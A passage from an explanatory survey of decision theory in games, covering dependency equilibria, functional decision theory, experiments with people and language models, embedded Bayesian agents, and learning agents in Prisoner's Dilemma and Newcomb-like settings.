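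The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach a good outcome. Spohn and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and 0 if they differ. If each believes that the other will always do the opposite, both expect 0 from either choice, so neither has a reason to change. This is a dependency equilibrium, although two players who chose independently by tossing coins would do better on average.

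The Prisoner's Dilemma also has lopsided dependency equilibria. In the most extreme one that Spohn's formulas allow, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Row defecting while Column cooperates each have probability 1/3. Row then averages 2 and Column averages 1. Column cannot gain by defecting more often, because Row always defects when Column does. Spohn and colleagues prove that no dependency equilibrium gives a player less on average than their *security level*, the most they can guarantee with a single act, which is 1 for both players here.

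This floor is lower than it seems because it leaves out what a player could guarantee by randomising. Spohn finds that Matching Pennies has dependency equilibria with any degree of bias towards matching or differing coins. Dependence between players' choices can therefore hurt them as well as help them. Row may win every round, while Column, who believes that Row's coin will match whichever side Column shows, sees no way to improve. A fair coin toss would not protect Column, because perfect dependence between the moves is equivalent to Row being able to predict the coin.

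Dependency equilibrium is also very permissive mathematically. Nash equilibria are normally isolated points, but dependency equilibria usually form curves in games with two players and two acts each, and sets of higher dimension in larger games. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) treats the two concepts as opposite ends of a spectrum and studies what lies between them. It represents the players as nodes in a graph and allows only the dependencies that the graph encodes. This would suit a game between two copies of one program and a third player whose choice is independent of theirs.

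### Spohn's justification

The obvious objection to dependency equilibria is that they make no causal sense. If Row's move depends on Column's and Column's on Row's, there seems to be a causal loop, yet when the players move separately, neither move can affect the other. Spohn devoted much of *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) to this objection.

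His answer begins with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, some common cause explains the correlation. Two prisoners may have committed crimes together for years, with many chances to influence each other's thinking. Once the police put them in separate cells, they can no longer affect each other's acts, but they need not stop believing that they will act alike.

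A causal decision theorist can reply that a causal model of a choice treats the act as an intervention, which by definition has no causes inside the model. A player who models their own act this way cannot also believe that it shares a cause with another player's act. Spohn thinks this reply confuses two points of view. An action has causes like any other event, and the most natural candidate is the agent's *decision situation*, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which the agent acts. An ordinary model of a decision as a whole describes this situation, but the situation is not one of the items in the model. Spohn calls a model that does include it *reflexive*. In a reflexive model, the players can recognise that their decision situations have a shared history and that their acts are therefore related.

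Spohn says in *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* that the players' actions in such a game are causally independent by definition, but their decisions need not be. He does not regard this as a rejection of causal reasoning. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he uses reflexive models to argue that causal decision theorists, too, should take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

Spohn is motivated by the Prisoner's Dilemma played a known number of times. The standard argument starts from the last round, in which rational players defect, and works back to the conclusion that they defect in every round. Spohn considers this conclusion "an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality". Someone who finds constant defection merely unfortunate will have less reason to look for a new equilibrium concept.

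In his 2007 account, Spohn treats the link between the players' decisions as an entanglement that they can choose to keep or give up. Players who give it up will defect, while those who keep it can justify cooperating. A causal decision theorist will want to know why a player should maintain it, and the account leaves a gap at this crucial step. If Row can break the entanglement while Column maintains it, Row gets 3 instead of 2 by doing so. If Row cannot, it is hard to see in what sense Row is free to break it. Spohn only outlines the argument there and admits that whether it succeeds is an open question.

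Spohn and colleagues' other defences are stronger because they copy well-known defences of Nash equilibrium. Luce and Raiffa's argument about public theories also works for players who maximise conditional expected payoff, because some player would have reason to depart from any well-known theory that recommended anything other than a dependency equilibrium. Similarly, players who know the game and one another's rationality and beliefs, and know that the others know these things, will be in a dependency equilibrium. In both cases the conclusion changes because "rational" now means something different. These results show that the new concept is as coherent as the old one, but they cannot persuade anyone who rejects the evidential standard of rationality.

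In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) suggest that players can be similar without having any history with each other. The players may have a common origin, like animals with the same genes or AI systems built on the same model, or they may independently find the same solution to the same task. The paper builds on Spohn's work to define its own *embedded equilibrium* for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

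Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami proposed a closely related concept, *evidential equilibrium*, in 2015. In their theory, each player has a rule for inferring what the others will do from the player's own choice, and picks the strategy that is best if the inference is correct. The inference may be wrong, so a player can be in an evidential equilibrium while badly overestimating how similar the others are. Spohn and colleagues regard the version with consistent beliefs as the closest existing concept to their own. The main difference is that al-Nowaihi and Dhami treat evidential reasoning as a mental shortcut or bias that helps explain how people behave, while Spohn thinks that fully rational players may reason this way.

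### Functional decision theory in games

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with the evidential side about twins but think it counts too many correlations. They compare twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can infer that the other does too, although neither affects the other. It would be absurd to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the sum stayed the same. But if both calculators happen to be pink, nothing follows about what colour the second would have been if the first had been green. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two answers *subjunctive dependence*. An FDT agent takes account of it and ignores mere coincidences.

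This gives them a reply to Lewis's claim that a prisoner always does better by defecting. The claim holds the twin's move fixed while changing the agent's own. To an FDT agent, this is like holding the sum fixed while changing the answer on one calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that each way of evaluating acts has its own version of the principle that one should never choose an act that is worse in every case. Cooperating with a twin is such an act by the causal version but not by the functional one. One must already have chosen a theory to apply the principle, so one cannot use it to decide between the theories.

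The following table compares evidential and functional players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An 80% match means that, whichever act a player chooses, the other player has an 80% chance of choosing the same act.

| Relation to the other player | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 80% match because both run the same procedure, with some errors | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 80% match through a background influence that affects both players | Cooperate, unless the player can already observe the influence | Defect |
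| No connection | Defect | Defect |

In the third case, the background influence might be a shared upbringing that makes some pairs of siblings trusting and others suspicious. An EDT player who cannot tell how the upbringing affected her will treat her cooperation as a sign that her sibling is trusting too. But if she already knows that she is trusting, she may learn nothing more about her sibling from her choice, in which case she will defect. Ellery Eells used this idea, the *tickle defence*, to argue that EDT agrees with CDT in many such cases.

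The defence does not always save EDT. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays, even if she has perfect self-knowledge. An FDT agent refuses, because the termites do not depend on her decision procedure. A player who can create correlations of this kind can take money from EDT agents whenever she likes.

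Some of the successes that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT in games do not involve leaving Nash equilibrium. They describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Ten FDT agents recognise that their decisions depend on the same reasoning, so they vote. Ten CDT agents who know one another to be CDT agents stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote. Everyone voting and everyone staying at home are both Nash equilibria, and FDT helps the players reach the better one. A CDT agent would also vote if she thought there was more than one chance in a thousand that the other nine would.

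Blackmail is similar. Suppose a blackmailer can start a process that will cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she will start it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the process is running, so she threatens them. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand, provided that the blackmailer errs less than once in a thousand predictions, and so she rarely receives one. With a perfect predictor, "never pay" and "never threaten" are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium, though game theorists usually reject it because refusing would be ruinous if a threat ever came. The clear departures from equilibrium occur only when the players' acts are linked and each would gain by changing her own act if the other's stayed fixed, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

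If Column's move has no connection with Row's, both theories recommend defecting, just as CDT does. Dissimilar players need another way to cooperate, such as reading each other's code.

The hard cases involve players who are similar but not copies. An evidential player can estimate p from how often similar people have made the same choice. An FDT player must know how much of the other player's reasoning would change if her own procedure gave a different output, which requires an account of logical counterfactuals that FDT lacks. FDT therefore gives the most definite answers about perfect copies and accurate predictors, and the least guidance about two people who think somewhat alike.

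### What people and language models do

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had Princeton students play a series of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a different opponent (*Thinking through Uncertainty*, 1992). The students usually had to choose without knowing the other player's move, but in some games they learned it first.

| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
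| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

A player who would defect on learning the other player's move, whatever it was, has no obvious reason to cooperate before learning it. If the students had stable preferences and treated the other player's move as fixed, their cooperation rate when they didn't know the move should have been between 3% and 16%. An evidential player would behave as many of these students did. Once such a player knows the other's move, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, and only then is defecting clearly better.

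Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, because people may act as if their choice could influence the other player without believing that it does. The results also fit other explanations. Some students may not have thought through what they would do in each case. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, had already suggested that people find cooperation attractive because they think about what they can bring about together, not because they treat their own choice as evidence. On this account too, cooperation would lose its appeal once the other player had moved. 63% of the students defected even when they did not know the other player's choice, so at most a minority in this experiment reasoned evidentially.

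Later research on *social projection*, the tendency to expect others to act as one does, supports part of the evidential account. Joachim Krueger, Theresa DiDonato and David Freestone argued in 2012 that projection can lead people to cooperate, because someone who expects the other player to match their choice will prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People who cooperate tend to expect more cooperation from others than people who defect do. But the expectation may come before the choice. A person who expects kindness and likes to return it will cooperate for that reason, and the difference between 16% and 3% indicates that some of Shafir and Tversky's students had this motive.

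Equilibrium outcomes are no better as evidence of how people reason. Spohn and colleagues discuss a small ultimatum game in which one player proposes to divide $4 either equally or 3 to 1 in his own favour. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposing the unequal division is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, yet people in experiments often offer roughly equal shares. The equal division is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks the other player would refuse the unequal one at least a third of the time. But in a game with more possible divisions, every division is a dependency equilibrium, so almost any behaviour would fit.

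Copies of a language model resemble the twins in the thought experiments more closely than any two people do. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*, published by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues in late 2024, tests models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, while others are about cases on which they disagree. Models that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour EDT on the second. However, these questions ask for opinions about hypothetical cases, and a model that endorses cooperation with its copy may not cooperate in an actual game.

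Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested behaviour more directly. They had four language models play a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves, rather than against another AI agent, significantly changed how much they cooperated. An evidential player would respond to this information, but so would a model that had merely learned to associate playing against itself with a certain way of behaving. Because the game was repeated, a model could also have cooperated to encourage others to cooperate later, which a causal player would have good reason to do as well. A one-shot game that varied the probability of a match would be a better test, since an evidential player with the payoffs used in this report should switch from defecting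 to cooperating when that probability reaches 3/4.

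## Learners that predict their own actions

An evidential player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's choice matches its own often enough, but the argument includes no account of how the player would know this. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that start with a prior about their resemblance to others and revise it as they play. The researchers work out which equilibria such agents reach.

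They compare two kinds of Bayesian learner. A *decoupled* agent has a prior over environments, each of which gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. An *embedded* agent has a prior over universes, each of which also gives the probability of each action the agent itself might take. The embedded agent therefore predicts its own behaviour along with everyone else's, and each action it takes is evidence about which universe it is in.

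An agent can predict its own actions without being embedded in this sense. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, has separate models of its own policy and its environment. It updates the policy model only on its actions and the environment model only on its observations, so taking an action does not by itself change its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues classify it as decoupled.

### How an action becomes evidence

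Suppose Row is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. It thinks there is a 60% chance that Column is a copy of Row, whose move will match Row's, and a 40% chance that Column is an unrelated player. Row has no idea what it will do, so it gives cooperating and defecting equal probability, and it assigns the same probabilities to an unrelated Column's moves. There are four possible universes.

| Universe | Prior | If Row cooperates | If Row defects |
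|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first prior, for example, is 0.6 × 0.5 from the possibility that Column is a copy plus 0.4 × 0.25 from the possibility that it isn't. Column's move is fixed in each universe, and Row's move has no effect on it. But if Row cooperates, it can rule out the two universes where it defects. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives an 80% chance that Column cooperates. If Row defects, the same steps give 20%.

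In symbols, let h be the history so far, a the agent's own action and b the other player's. The agent's prediction is

ρ(b | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a)·λ(b | h), where w(λ | h, a) is proportional to w(λ | h)·λ(a | h).

The sum runs over universes λ, and w is the weight the agent gives each one. The action a appears only in the weights, not in λ(b | h), the probability of the other player's move within a universe. So the action carries information about the other player's move without causing it.

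With the usual payoffs, Row expects 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from cooperating and 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal agent could hold the same beliefs about universes and still defect. It would use its observations to update the weights, but not the action it is considering, so it would expect Column to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way. It would therefore expect 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating.

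Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, since the first assumes that cooperating is the right result and the second is about engineering.

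The calculation also works only if Row is unsure what it will do. If Row were certain of its move, like the agent in *Embedded Agency* that knows it will take the ten-dollar bill, one column of the table would have no values. Meulemans and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*, which requires the agent's beliefs to give every finite history positive probability, including histories in which the agent does things it would never do. A prior meets this condition if it includes even one universe in which everything happens at random.

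### Two new equilibrium concepts

Meulemans and colleagues first define an equilibrium in terms of what the agents themselves believe. In a repeated game, a set of policies and beliefs is an ε-*subjective embedded equilibrium* if two conditions hold:

- Each agent's policy maximises its expected payoff according to its own beliefs, with each action treated as evidence in the way just described.
- Each agent's beliefs about how the game will go, including its own moves, are within ε of the truth. (The distance is the largest difference between the believed and the true probability of any event.)

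Their main theorem gives conditions under which embedded agents end up in such an equilibrium. The game must be infinitely repeated, and every agent must see all past moves and know its own payoffs. Each agent must play a best response in the evidential sense, and its prior must have a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. Then for every ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the rest of the game is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium.

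The grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet here than it was for Kalai and Lehrer's players, because the true universe contains the agent. An agent's prior determines its policy, which is part of the universe the prior has to cover, so changing the prior to fit the universe also changes the universe. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can solve this problem too. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which makes predictions about programs that can themselves use it.

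In the limit, an agent may become certain of its own policy and give every other action zero probability. The exact version of the concept, without ε, therefore defines beliefs about those actions as limits of beliefs that give every possibility positive probability, as Spohn does for dependency equilibria. Mutual cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is then a subjective embedded equilibrium, since each twin can believe that if it defected, the other would too.

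The theorem does not imply that embedded agents leave Nash equilibrium. Suppose that an agent's prior is *decoupled*, meaning that the probability it gives to any combination of its own policy and an environment is the product of their separate probabilities:

w(λ) = w(π)·w(ν),

where universe λ consists of policy π and environment ν. Its own actions then tell it nothing about the other players. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it behaves exactly like a decoupled agent. If all the agents have priors of this kind, play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, just as Kalai and Lehrer found. In the table above, this happens if Row is sure that Column isn't a copy. Every universe then has a probability of 0.25, Column cooperates half the time whatever Row does, and Row defects.

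An embedded agent can therefore depart from Nash equilibrium only if it has both a prior that links its policy to the other agents' policies and a rule that treats its own actions as evidence. Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle agents do not treat their actions as evidence.

### A shared standard for actions nobody takes

Play cannot refute an agent's beliefs about what would follow an action it never takes. Two agents in a subjective embedded equilibrium can therefore disagree about the consequences of such an action, and both can be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues define *embedded equilibrium* to remove this freedom. In it, the players' policies are common knowledge, and the players share a distribution q over the universes that are possible given how they are related. This distribution could come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer who makes one program play against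 itself.

For actions that a player's policy sometimes takes, the player uses the true probabilities of what the others do. For actions the policy never takes, the player uses q, conditional on the action. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if q allows the universe they produce and each policy is a best response under these probabilities.

Suppose q is the prior in the table above and both players always cooperate, so each gets 2. A player who considers defecting uses q, which gives the other player a 20% chance of cooperating in that case, so the expected payoff from defecting is 1.4. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection isn't, because each player gets 1 and would expect 1.6 from cooperating. With this q, mutual cooperation is the only embedded equilibrium. Spohn's concept gives a much less sharp result for the same game, but only because it leaves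 open what q specifies.

Embedded equilibrium can also depart from Nash equilibrium for reasons that have nothing to do with similarity. Suppose q treats the players as unrelated and gives each a 40% chance of cooperating. If both always cooperate, each gets 2. A player who considers defecting, which is outside its policy, sets aside what it knows about the other player's policy and goes back to q. Using q's 40%, defecting is worth only 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium even though nothing connects the players. A causal decision theorist would call this a mistake, and an evidential one should be uneasy too, since defecting is no evidence about an unrelated player.

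Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but the converse is false. Embedded agents in repeated games are sure to reach a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to show that the agents also approach an embedded equilibrium.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent values only its payoff in the current round. Neither agent therefore has the usual reasons to cooperate in repeated games, such as building a reputation or avoiding punishment for defection. Both agents run the same program, but neither knows this. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies.

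Let m(k) be the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects in each of the first k rounds if the opponent does so too. Suppose both agents have defected k times. If they are copies, this needed only one policy of that kind, so it had probability m(k). If they are unrelated, it needed two, and the probability was m(k)². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other agent is a copy is now

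c = α / (α + (1 − α)·m(k)).

A copy will match whatever the agent does next. An unrelated agent will cooperate with some probability r that does not depend on the agent's move. With the payoffs used here, which are also the ones Meulemans and colleagues give for the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent expects 2[c + (1 − c)r] from cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − c)r from defecting. The difference is 2c − 1, so cooperating is better exactly when the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy. Substituting the formula for c turns this into a condition on the prior:

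α > m(k) / (1 + m(k)).

Suppose that α = 0.3, that half of the pool defects in the first round, and that 40% of the pool defects in both of the first two rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m(k) | α must exceed | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.52 | Cooperate |

The agents defect twice and then cooperate. Because they run the same program, they switch in the same round. Two unrelated players would probably not have switched together, so each agent becomes more confident that the other is a copy, and they cooperate from then on.

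The agents do not cooperate with every opponent. Against a program that always defects, the agent would also cooperate in the third round, but it would get 0 instead of 1. Copies with a deterministic policy never make different moves in this game, so a single mismatch proves that the opponent isn't a copy, and the agent would defect in every later round. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the mismatch comes in the first round, and the agent earns 3 a round by defecting forever.

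With a lower α, copies may never cooperate. Suppose α = 0.2, and 30% of the pool would defect forever against an opponent that does the same. As the rounds of mutual defection pass, m(k) falls towards 0.3 and the probability that the opponent is a copy rises towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%, but never reaches one half. Further rounds provide less and less evidence because each agent comes to think that it is itself a habitual defector, and so expects mutual defection to continue whether its opponent is a copy or an unrelated habitual defector. These agents also end up in a subjective embedded equilibrium, but with half the payoff.

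### Where the prior comes from

In this example, two pairs of identical agents with the same decision theory can get different payoffs, 2 or 1 a round, depending on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. A universe with two copies of an agent takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because the description needs to include the copies' program only once.

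However, the example already counts much of this saving. The possibility that both agents are copies with policy π has a weight of α times the prior of π, while the possibility that both have policy π by coincidence has a weight of 1 − α times the square of that prior. The prior isn't squared for copies because their program is described only once, which is why c rises as m(k) falls. α itself more closely reflects the relative lengths of the instructions "the second agent runs the same program" and "the second agent runs another program". If they are equally long, α is about 0.5. This is still high enough for cooperation from the second round on, as long as some policies in the pool cooperate in the first, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the argument for a high α.

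They also prove a general result about the *Solomonoff prior*, which covers all the universes that a program can generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, so an agent that follows Occam's razor strictly cannot have fully decoupled beliefs. But the theorem guarantees only that the link is greater than zero, which may not be enough to make an evidential player cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

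A second argument for coupled priors is that they lead to better predictions. Meulemans and colleagues measure the *degree of functional similarity* in a universe by

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π)·w(ν))],

which compares the weight of the universe with what it would be if policy and environment were independent. If α = 0.3 and two agents share a policy with a prior of 0.1, the weight of that universe is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037 instead of 0.01, and S is about 1.9 bits. An upper bound on the agent's total prediction error over the whole game is lower by this amount. If the two agents have different policies, S is about −0.5 bits and the bound is higher. Expecting a copy therefore costs little if one is wrong and helps more if one is right.

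Meulemans and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose, and that some strongly coupled priors give exactly the same predictions as decoupled ones. They prove instead that a coupled prior does at least as well as its decoupled counterpart on average over all universes. But that average is weighted by the agent's own prior, so the result does not protect an agent that greatly overestimates how many of the players it meets are copies of itself.

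The choice of pool matters as much as α. Every policy in the pool is deterministic, so an agent that considers defecting after a long run of cooperation can only infer that its policy was different from what it had assumed, and that a copy would have the same policy. If the pool also contained policies that occasionally make random errors, and each copy erred independently, the agent could attribute an unexpected defection to its own error. The defection would then be little evidence about the other agent, which would weaken the argument for cooperating. The same difficulty arose for evidential twins who expect to defect and regard their own cooperation as an accident.

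### Agents that do not know the rules

In the repeated games above, agents know the payoffs and that all players move at once. Meulemans and colleagues also consider a more general setting where each agent sees only its own observations and rewards and may not know how its actions lead to them. The agents' private histories act like the private signals in Aumann's correlated equilibrium. In this setting, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a correlated version of the ε-subjective embedded equilibrium.

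In this setting, the subjective concepts no longer distinguish the two kinds of agent. A decoupled agent in a repeated game has to predict the other player's move without reference to its own, because it knows the moves are simultaneous. But an agent that doesn't know the rules may believe that its actions cause any pattern of observations and rewards. Meulemans and colleagues note that for every embedded agent there is a decoupled agent that behaves in the same way. The decoupled agent is certain of one environment, which responds to each action as the embedded agent predicts.

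Subjective equilibrium requires only that each agent does as well as it can by its own beliefs and that those beliefs fit what it observes. If an embedded agent's policy meets these conditions, so does the matching decoupled agent's, and vice versa. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a decoupled agent could believe it is alone with a machine that pays 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It would cooperate, receive 2 every time and never see anything that contradicts its belief. An embedded agent would also cooperate, because it expects its twin to do the same.

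The agents would still differ if they explored by Thompson sampling, because one is certain of its environment and the other isn't. Nash equilibrium and embedded equilibrium would also still differ, since they evaluate defection by standards outside the agent's beliefs. By the Nash standard, an agent that defects against a cooperating twin gets 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. By the embedded standard, with q as in the first table, the agent's expected payoff from defecting is 1.4, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. So cooperation among learners in a complicated environment is not by itself a sign that they reason evidentially.

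### Learning by trial and error

A decoupled agent that occasionally tried defecting could find out whether the machine it imagines is real. The result would depend on exactly what the agent and its twin share. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies simple learners of this kind. They have no model of the world or of themselves. They keep a running estimate of the average reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try others.

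In the environments that Bell and colleagues consider, rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their example is a self-driving car. In a trial where the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, careful driving may look better because it reduces accidents. But if cars of this type always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys will take much longer. The trial doesn't show this because other drivers respond to the car's policy, not to what it does that day.

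They write Newcomb's problem in this form with smaller amounts of money. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, then taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

p·10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is greatest at p = 1. The best policy is therefore always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But whatever p is, the learner's records show that taking both boxes pays 5 more. It takes both more and more often, and its reward falls towards 5.

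Bell and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Consider a learner that increasingly takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Any policy it converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. When the learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable if and only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. So twins that learn this way cannot settle on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both would be better off cooperating.

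This result concerns twins that share a policy but choose their actions separately. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees the action itself and the agent cannot randomise in a way that the predictor fails to anticipate. The learner then discovers that taking one box is followed by the larger reward. The same should hold for twins. If they use the same random numbers, their moves always match, so each receives a reward of 2 after cooperating and 1 after defecting, and learns to cooperate. Whether or not the twins share random numbers, they learn by the same method and have no view about causation. But an experimental move by one twin changes the other's move only if they share the random numbers.

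*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises this framework to environments that respond to what the agent would do after any imaginary history. One of its environments keeps a copy of the agent and trains it to find out how the agent would behave if it had never received a reward. The paper remarks that taking one box is clearly optimal in this form of Newcomb's problem. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem, because a learner can fail to converge to an optimal policy.

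The theorem has two limitations. First, it assumes that the learner keeps exploring. If the learner stops, the theorem's weaker version implies only that the actions it still takes have equal rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so twins that stop exploring early enough could keep cooperating out of ignorance.

Second, the learner's policy may not converge at all. Every environment in which small changes of policy have small effects contains a ratifiable policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, where Death goes to the city he expects the agent to choose, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random experiments, so it always strongly favours one city and never converges to an even mixture. Learners that choose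 more smoothly can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, and a learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again. Equilibrium therefore limits which policies these learners can converge to, but doesn't guarantee that they converge.

### Cooperation among trained networks

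Several of the researchers who developed the theory of embedded agents have since tested a practical version of such agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. Each payoff is 1 less than in the version used above.

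Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five parameters: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues chose these parameters at random for every game. The networks' input didn't include the type of opponent, so they could infer it only from the opponent's moves.

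They used two training methods. One, *advantage actor-critic*, is a standard method that adjusts a network towards actions that turn out better than expected. The other, *predictive policy improvement*, is their approximation of an embedded agent. It trains a network to predict the whole sequence of a game, including its own actions. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then makes actions with better simulated results more likely:

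π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h)·exp(β·Q(h, a)).

Here p(a | h) is the network's prediction of its own action, Q(h, a) is the average simulated reward, and β controls the size of the adjustment. Weis and colleagues then retrain the network on games played with the improved policy, so it learns to predict that policy's actions. They repeat this for 30 phases, adding 20,000 games in each.

With both methods, the networks learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and each time the networks ended up defecting.

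| Training | Outcome between learning networks |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, identity revealed at the start | Defection |
| Only another learning network as opponent | Defection |

Weis and colleagues explain the results in three steps, which they tested separately. First, a network that meets many unknown opponents learns to infer during a game how its opponent plays and to respond as well as it can. Second, this flexibility makes it vulnerable to *extortion*, in which an opponent rewards and punishes it so that it cooperates more than its share. When they trained a new network against a frozen copy of a flexible one, the new network learned to extort it. Third, when two extortionate networks played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

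The last step was less reliable with the standard method, where some pairs started to cooperate but later went back to defecting. In the second step, the exploiter trained with the standard method earned more, about 1.25 a round compared with about 0.9 for the one trained with the predictive method, although the two faced different opponents.

This mechanism isn't evidential reasoning. The networks trained with the standard method also cooperated, although they do not predict their own actions. In both variants that ended in defection, the learning networks were still similar to each other, and in one variant each received a signal that distinguished another learning network from the fixed strategies. An evidential player with a high enough prior for similarity should have seen this as a reason to cooperate. The predictive networks may have had little chance to learn a link between their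 own moves and their opponent's, because the two players in each recorded game chose their moves separately.

The results also don't show learners going beyond Nash equilibrium. Weis and colleagues treat the 100-round game as an approximation of an infinite one, which has cooperative Nash equilibria. Independent learners usually end up defecting instead of reaching those equilibria, and this is the problem the researchers set out to solve.

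Weis and colleagues prove that if each predictive network perfectly predicts the games that it and its opponents produce, the networks' policies are consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. This result assumes perfect prediction, but their existence proofs establish only weaker kinds of stability, such as a point where small adjustments no longer improve the predictions.

The proof also needs beliefs about actions that the networks never take, so it assumes they believe that any such action would be followed by the worst possible reward forever. Nearly any behaviour, including constant defection, is optimal for an agent that believes this. The theorem therefore applies equally to the networks that defected and those that cooperated.

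## The case that cooperation is an equilibrium of a larger game

Dependency equilibria and embedded equilibria allow cooperation because they change how a player evaluates the acts it does not take. Other researchers keep Nash's definition and change the game. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and then chooses a move. If Row replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, Column's program reads different code and may respond differently. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Someone who takes this view can accept that equilibrium limits every decision theory and still expect some rational players to cooperate, since the limit applies to the choice of programs.

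### Programs that cooperate with their copies

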